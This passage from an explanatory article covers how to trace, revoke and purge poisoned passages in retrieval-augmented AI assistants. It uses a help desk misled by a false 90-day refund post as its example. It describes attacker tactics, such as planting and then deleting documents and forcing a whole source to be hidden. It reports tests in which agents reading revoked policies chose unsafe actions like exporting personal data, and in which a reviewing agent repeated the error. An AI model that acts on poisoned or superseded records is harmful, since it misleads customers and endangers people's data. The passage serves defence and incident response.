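Their replacement, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for a verdict on each chunk. It works down the ranked list in groups of k, generates an answer from each group, and stops once half the groups no longer reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores every chunk it has covered on three measures:

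- the similarity of its embedding to the question's;
- how well a small model can predict the question from the chunk;
- how probable the chunk makes the wrong answer.

RAGOrigin puts the three measures on a common scale, averages them, sorts the chunks into two clusters and treats the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned. After it removed those chunks, none of the nine attacks in the main test succeeded more than 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. Because the clustering always produces two groups, someone has to establish that poison caused the error before acting on the result.

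Neither method identifies who supplied a chunk. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz find the supplier by hashing the suspect text and looking up the matching entry in the provenance records. This took 79 microseconds per chunk, compared with 1.7 seconds for RAGForensics on the same computer. They ran RAGForensics with a small local model, and it wrongly flagged 13% of the clean passages, so the low error rates in the original tests may depend on a stronger judge model.

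A hash lookup fails if even one character has changed. When Kapelinski and Kreutz rewrote about half of the suspect texts at random, the share they could trace fell from 99% to 50%. Investigators can avoid this by using the logged identifier to fetch the stored chunk, instead of copying text from an answer or the live page.

### Choosing how much to revoke

Xu and colleagues compared three scopes in their study of provisional visibility. All three removed all the poison, but they differed greatly in how much clean content they also removed.

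| Scope | Poison caught | Clean removals | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from the source | 100% | About 83% | Someone has compromised the publisher or its credentials |
| Everything from the ingestion batch | 100% | About 43% | One ingestion run or document version is suspect |
| The item and its exact lineage | 100% | 0% | The problem is confined to known items, and the lineage is reliable |

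The percentages come from one test workload and would change with the mix of content. In the RAGtrap tests, revoking by source removed 618 planted chunks and no clean ones because Kapelinski and Kreutz had given all the planted chunks a single attacker identity that supplied nothing else. Revoking by source removes little useful content when the source is one malicious account, but a great deal when it is a forum with thousands of useful posts.

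Deleting whole documents is a poor substitute for deleting only the poisoned passages. When Kapelinski and Kreutz deleted 206 documents that each contained three planted passages, 52% of the chunks they removed were clean. Similarly, deleting a help-desk page because of one malicious comment would also remove the legitimate content above it.

The narrowest scope removes only what the lineage records connect to the bad item, so those records must be reliable. Suppose the nightly digest repeats the 90-day claim, but the software failed to record the forum post as one of the digest's sources. Revoking the post and its recorded descendants would leave the digest in use. If the firm doubts its lineage records, it can revoke every digest written since the post entered the index and regenerate them from clean sources.

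The firm may also have too little evidence to justify a narrow revocation. From one bad post by "marlow77", it can't tell whether the customer made a mistake, planted other posts or lost control of the account. It could immediately hide all the account's posts, review them and restore the harmless ones. Hiding harmless posts for a day usually does less damage than leaving a second poisoned post in place, but an attacker could exploit this policy by planting obvious poison through a source the firm relies on, so that the firm hides the whole source.

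### Confirming that retrieval has stopped

Marking an entry "revoked" doesn't contain it until every search applies the new status, because the database may answer searches from a slightly older copy of the data.

Xu and colleagues measured this delay in Milvus, which lets operators choose how up to date a search must be. Under *strong* consistency, a search reflects every earlier change. Under *session* consistency, it reflects earlier changes by the same client. *Bounded* consistency allows a limited lag, and *eventual* consistency guarantees only that the data will catch up. The researchers hid 200 items at each setting, with and without a backlog of other work, and searched for them repeatedly.

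| Consistency | Stale results | Delay before the item disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or session | None in 200 events per cell | Too short to measure |
| Bounded or eventual | Yes | Median of 0.29–0.33 seconds; 95th percentile of 0.38–0.43 seconds |

These figures come from a single run on one computer with 200 stored items. Under strong and session consistency, the slower searches took about 0.42 seconds, so the test could have missed a shorter delay. Session consistency covers only the client that made the change, so an administrator checking a revocation could no longer find the post while a customer's search still returned it.

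When Xu and colleagues used a filter inside Milvus Lite to exclude revoked items, 29–48% of searches made immediately after a revocation still returned the revoked item. No revoked item came back when they instead checked a separate status database after every search.

For a help desk with 20 refund questions a day, a delay of 0.4 seconds hardly matters, but delays in the software around the database can be much longer. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found in 2024 that Microsoft's Copilot kept using a false sales report for about 42 seconds after they deleted it. When they removed the false text but kept the document, Copilot kept repeating it for about 74 seconds. They attribute this to Copilot searching an index that it refreshed only periodically.

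During that time, Copilot still cited the report, but the link no longer worked, so a reader could not check the source. An attacker could plant a document, wait for someone to use it and then delete it. The firm's log should therefore keep a reference to the archived text as well as a link to the page.

To confirm containment, staff can ask the customer's original question and several rewordings through the same interface customers use. They should check the identifiers of the retrieved chunks, since the model might give the right answer even with the poison still in its prompt. Many vector databases use approximate search, which sometimes misses entries that are still there, so staff should also look up the poisoned chunk by its identifier.

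### When the mark has no effect

Some systems record that an entry is no longer valid and return it anyway. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (September 2026), Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested five memory systems for agents: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They wrote nine scenarios, most of which paired an outdated policy that permitted a harmful action with a current policy that forbade it. In one, the old policy let staff export personal data to outside vendors. Nine models then chose between a safe and an unsafe action, ten times per scenario.

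Two configurations, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its default filter turned off, returned the revoked record and ranked it above its replacement every time. Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of the 1,620 trials on these two configurations. The rate for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and more capable models did not clearly do better.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
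|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| A prompt telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the action the model chose | 18.1% |
| A filter in the store that excludes revoked records | 0% |

The prompt had little effect because the model received only the text of the two policies, with nothing to show which one was out of date. The filter removed the old policy before it reached the model. Mem0 also produced no unsafe actions with its default filter on, so the 43.1% figure doesn't describe mem0 with its default settings.

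The old records were the organisation's own policies or instructions, not text written to deceive a model, so the test measures whether revocation works rather than how dangerous poisoned entries are. Planted text that the organisation has revoked would reach the model by the same route and might be more persuasive.

Shen and colleagues also found that systems often fail to set the mark. When they supplied ordinary text explaining that one policy had replaced another, Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in four of the nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. Zep also didn't show the mark to applications, so they couldn't filter on it. The firm should set the status directly in the database rather than rely on telling the assistant that the 90-day rule is wrong.

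A filter can't remove conclusions that an agent has already saved. In a further test on Graphiti, agents that had chosen the unsafe action recorded their decision in memory. When the researchers stored each decision directly as a new record, agents on later tasks chose the unsafe action in 72–83% of runs, even with the filter on, because the new record was not marked as revoked. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal ingestion instead, it kept only 12% of them, and agents on later tasks chose the unsafe action in 8–13% of runs.

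Having a second agent review the first was a poor safeguard when both read from the same store. Without a filter, the reviewing agent chose the unsafe action in 96% of the cases where the first agent had. Filtering every agent's searches cut this to zero. At the help desk, the filter has to cover the customer assistant, the program that writes the nightly digest and any tool that staff use to check answers.

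### Purging the entry and its copies

Vector databases often use soft deletion, which marks an entry as deleted but leaves its data in storage (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026, *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*). Removing the data requires compaction, a resource-intensive process that rewrites the stored files without the deleted entries. The firm should find out when its database runs compaction and whether staff can start it themselves.

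Purging the index still leaves copies elsewhere:

| Copy | What to do |
|---|---|
| Cached answers | Delete every answer whose prompt included the chunk; if the cache doesn't record chunk identifiers, empty it |
| Cached search results | Delete the lists that contain the chunk's identifier |
| Open conversations | Start a new session, so that the model doesn't reuse its earlier answer |
| Digests, graph descriptions and agent notes | Follow the parent links, revoke what they lead to and generate clean versions |
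| Replicas and separate keyword indexes | Apply the revocation to each one and test it |
| Backups and exports | Keep the revocation mark until the last copy is gone |
| The original forum post | Ask the moderators to remove it, and block it from the next crawl |

Cached answers are easy to overlook because the assistant can repeat one without searching the index. RAGtrap supplies the chunk identifiers but leaves the clearing of caches to the software around it. Kapelinski and Kreutz needed only 43 microseconds to find and delete 100 chunks among 4.4 million, but they did this in a computer's memory, without caches, a network or permanent storage, so the figure gives little indication of how long a full clean-up takes.

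RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that an employee may also paste a false answer into a new document, which the system then indexes under that employee's name. Nothing links the new document to the deleted one, so the best way to find such copies is to search the index for the false claim itself, here "90 days" near the word "refund".

Restoring a backup can undo the clean-up. Suppose the firm revokes the post on 12 December. If a disk fails on 20 December and staff restore a backup from 10 December, the post comes back as a valid entry. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that operators keep revocation marks for as long as any snapshot or export contains the entry, and apply them during every restore or rebuild. They did not test restores or measure how long a purge takes.

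The marks have to be stored separately from the index, or the restore will overwrite them with the older list. A safe restore takes four steps:

1. Load the backup where queries can't reach it.
2. Apply the current list of revocations.
3. Ask the questions from past incidents and check which chunks come back.
4. Open the index to customers.

The ingestion program should also check this list, as it does the list of expired entries. RAGtrap also refuses all later content from a revoked source. This works when someone has taken over a vendor's website, but a forum user can open another account.

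### Keeping evidence while erasing data

Investigators want to keep the poisoned text, the account behind it and the log of who received it. But the text may contain personal data, and the person concerned may have a legal right to have it erased. Wibowo and Polyzos note that soft deletion makes erasure requests harder to honour. Xu and colleagues say their protocol guarantees that entries are excluded from searches, not that they are erased, and that access controls remain necessary until every retained copy is gone.

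The firm can reduce the conflict by storing the revocation mark separately from the text. To keep an entry out of future searches, the mark needs only the chunk's identifier, a hash of the text, the date and the reason. The full text can go into a restricted archive with its own deletion date, based on how long the investigation is likely to take. Any unalterable log should hold only identifiers and hashes, because the firm could never remove personal data from it.

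A plain hash can still reveal a short text. If a post consists of a standard phrase and a phone number, anyone with the hash can try every possible number until one matches. A keyed hash, which cannot be computed without a key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The firm can later destroy the key, but it can then no longer recognise the text if someone posts it again.

The retrieval log needs the most care because it also identifies the customers who received a reply based on the post. Some of them may still believe they have 90 days, and purging the index will not correct that. The firm should keep those log entries until it has sent each customer the correct rule, then delete the entries on its normal schedule.
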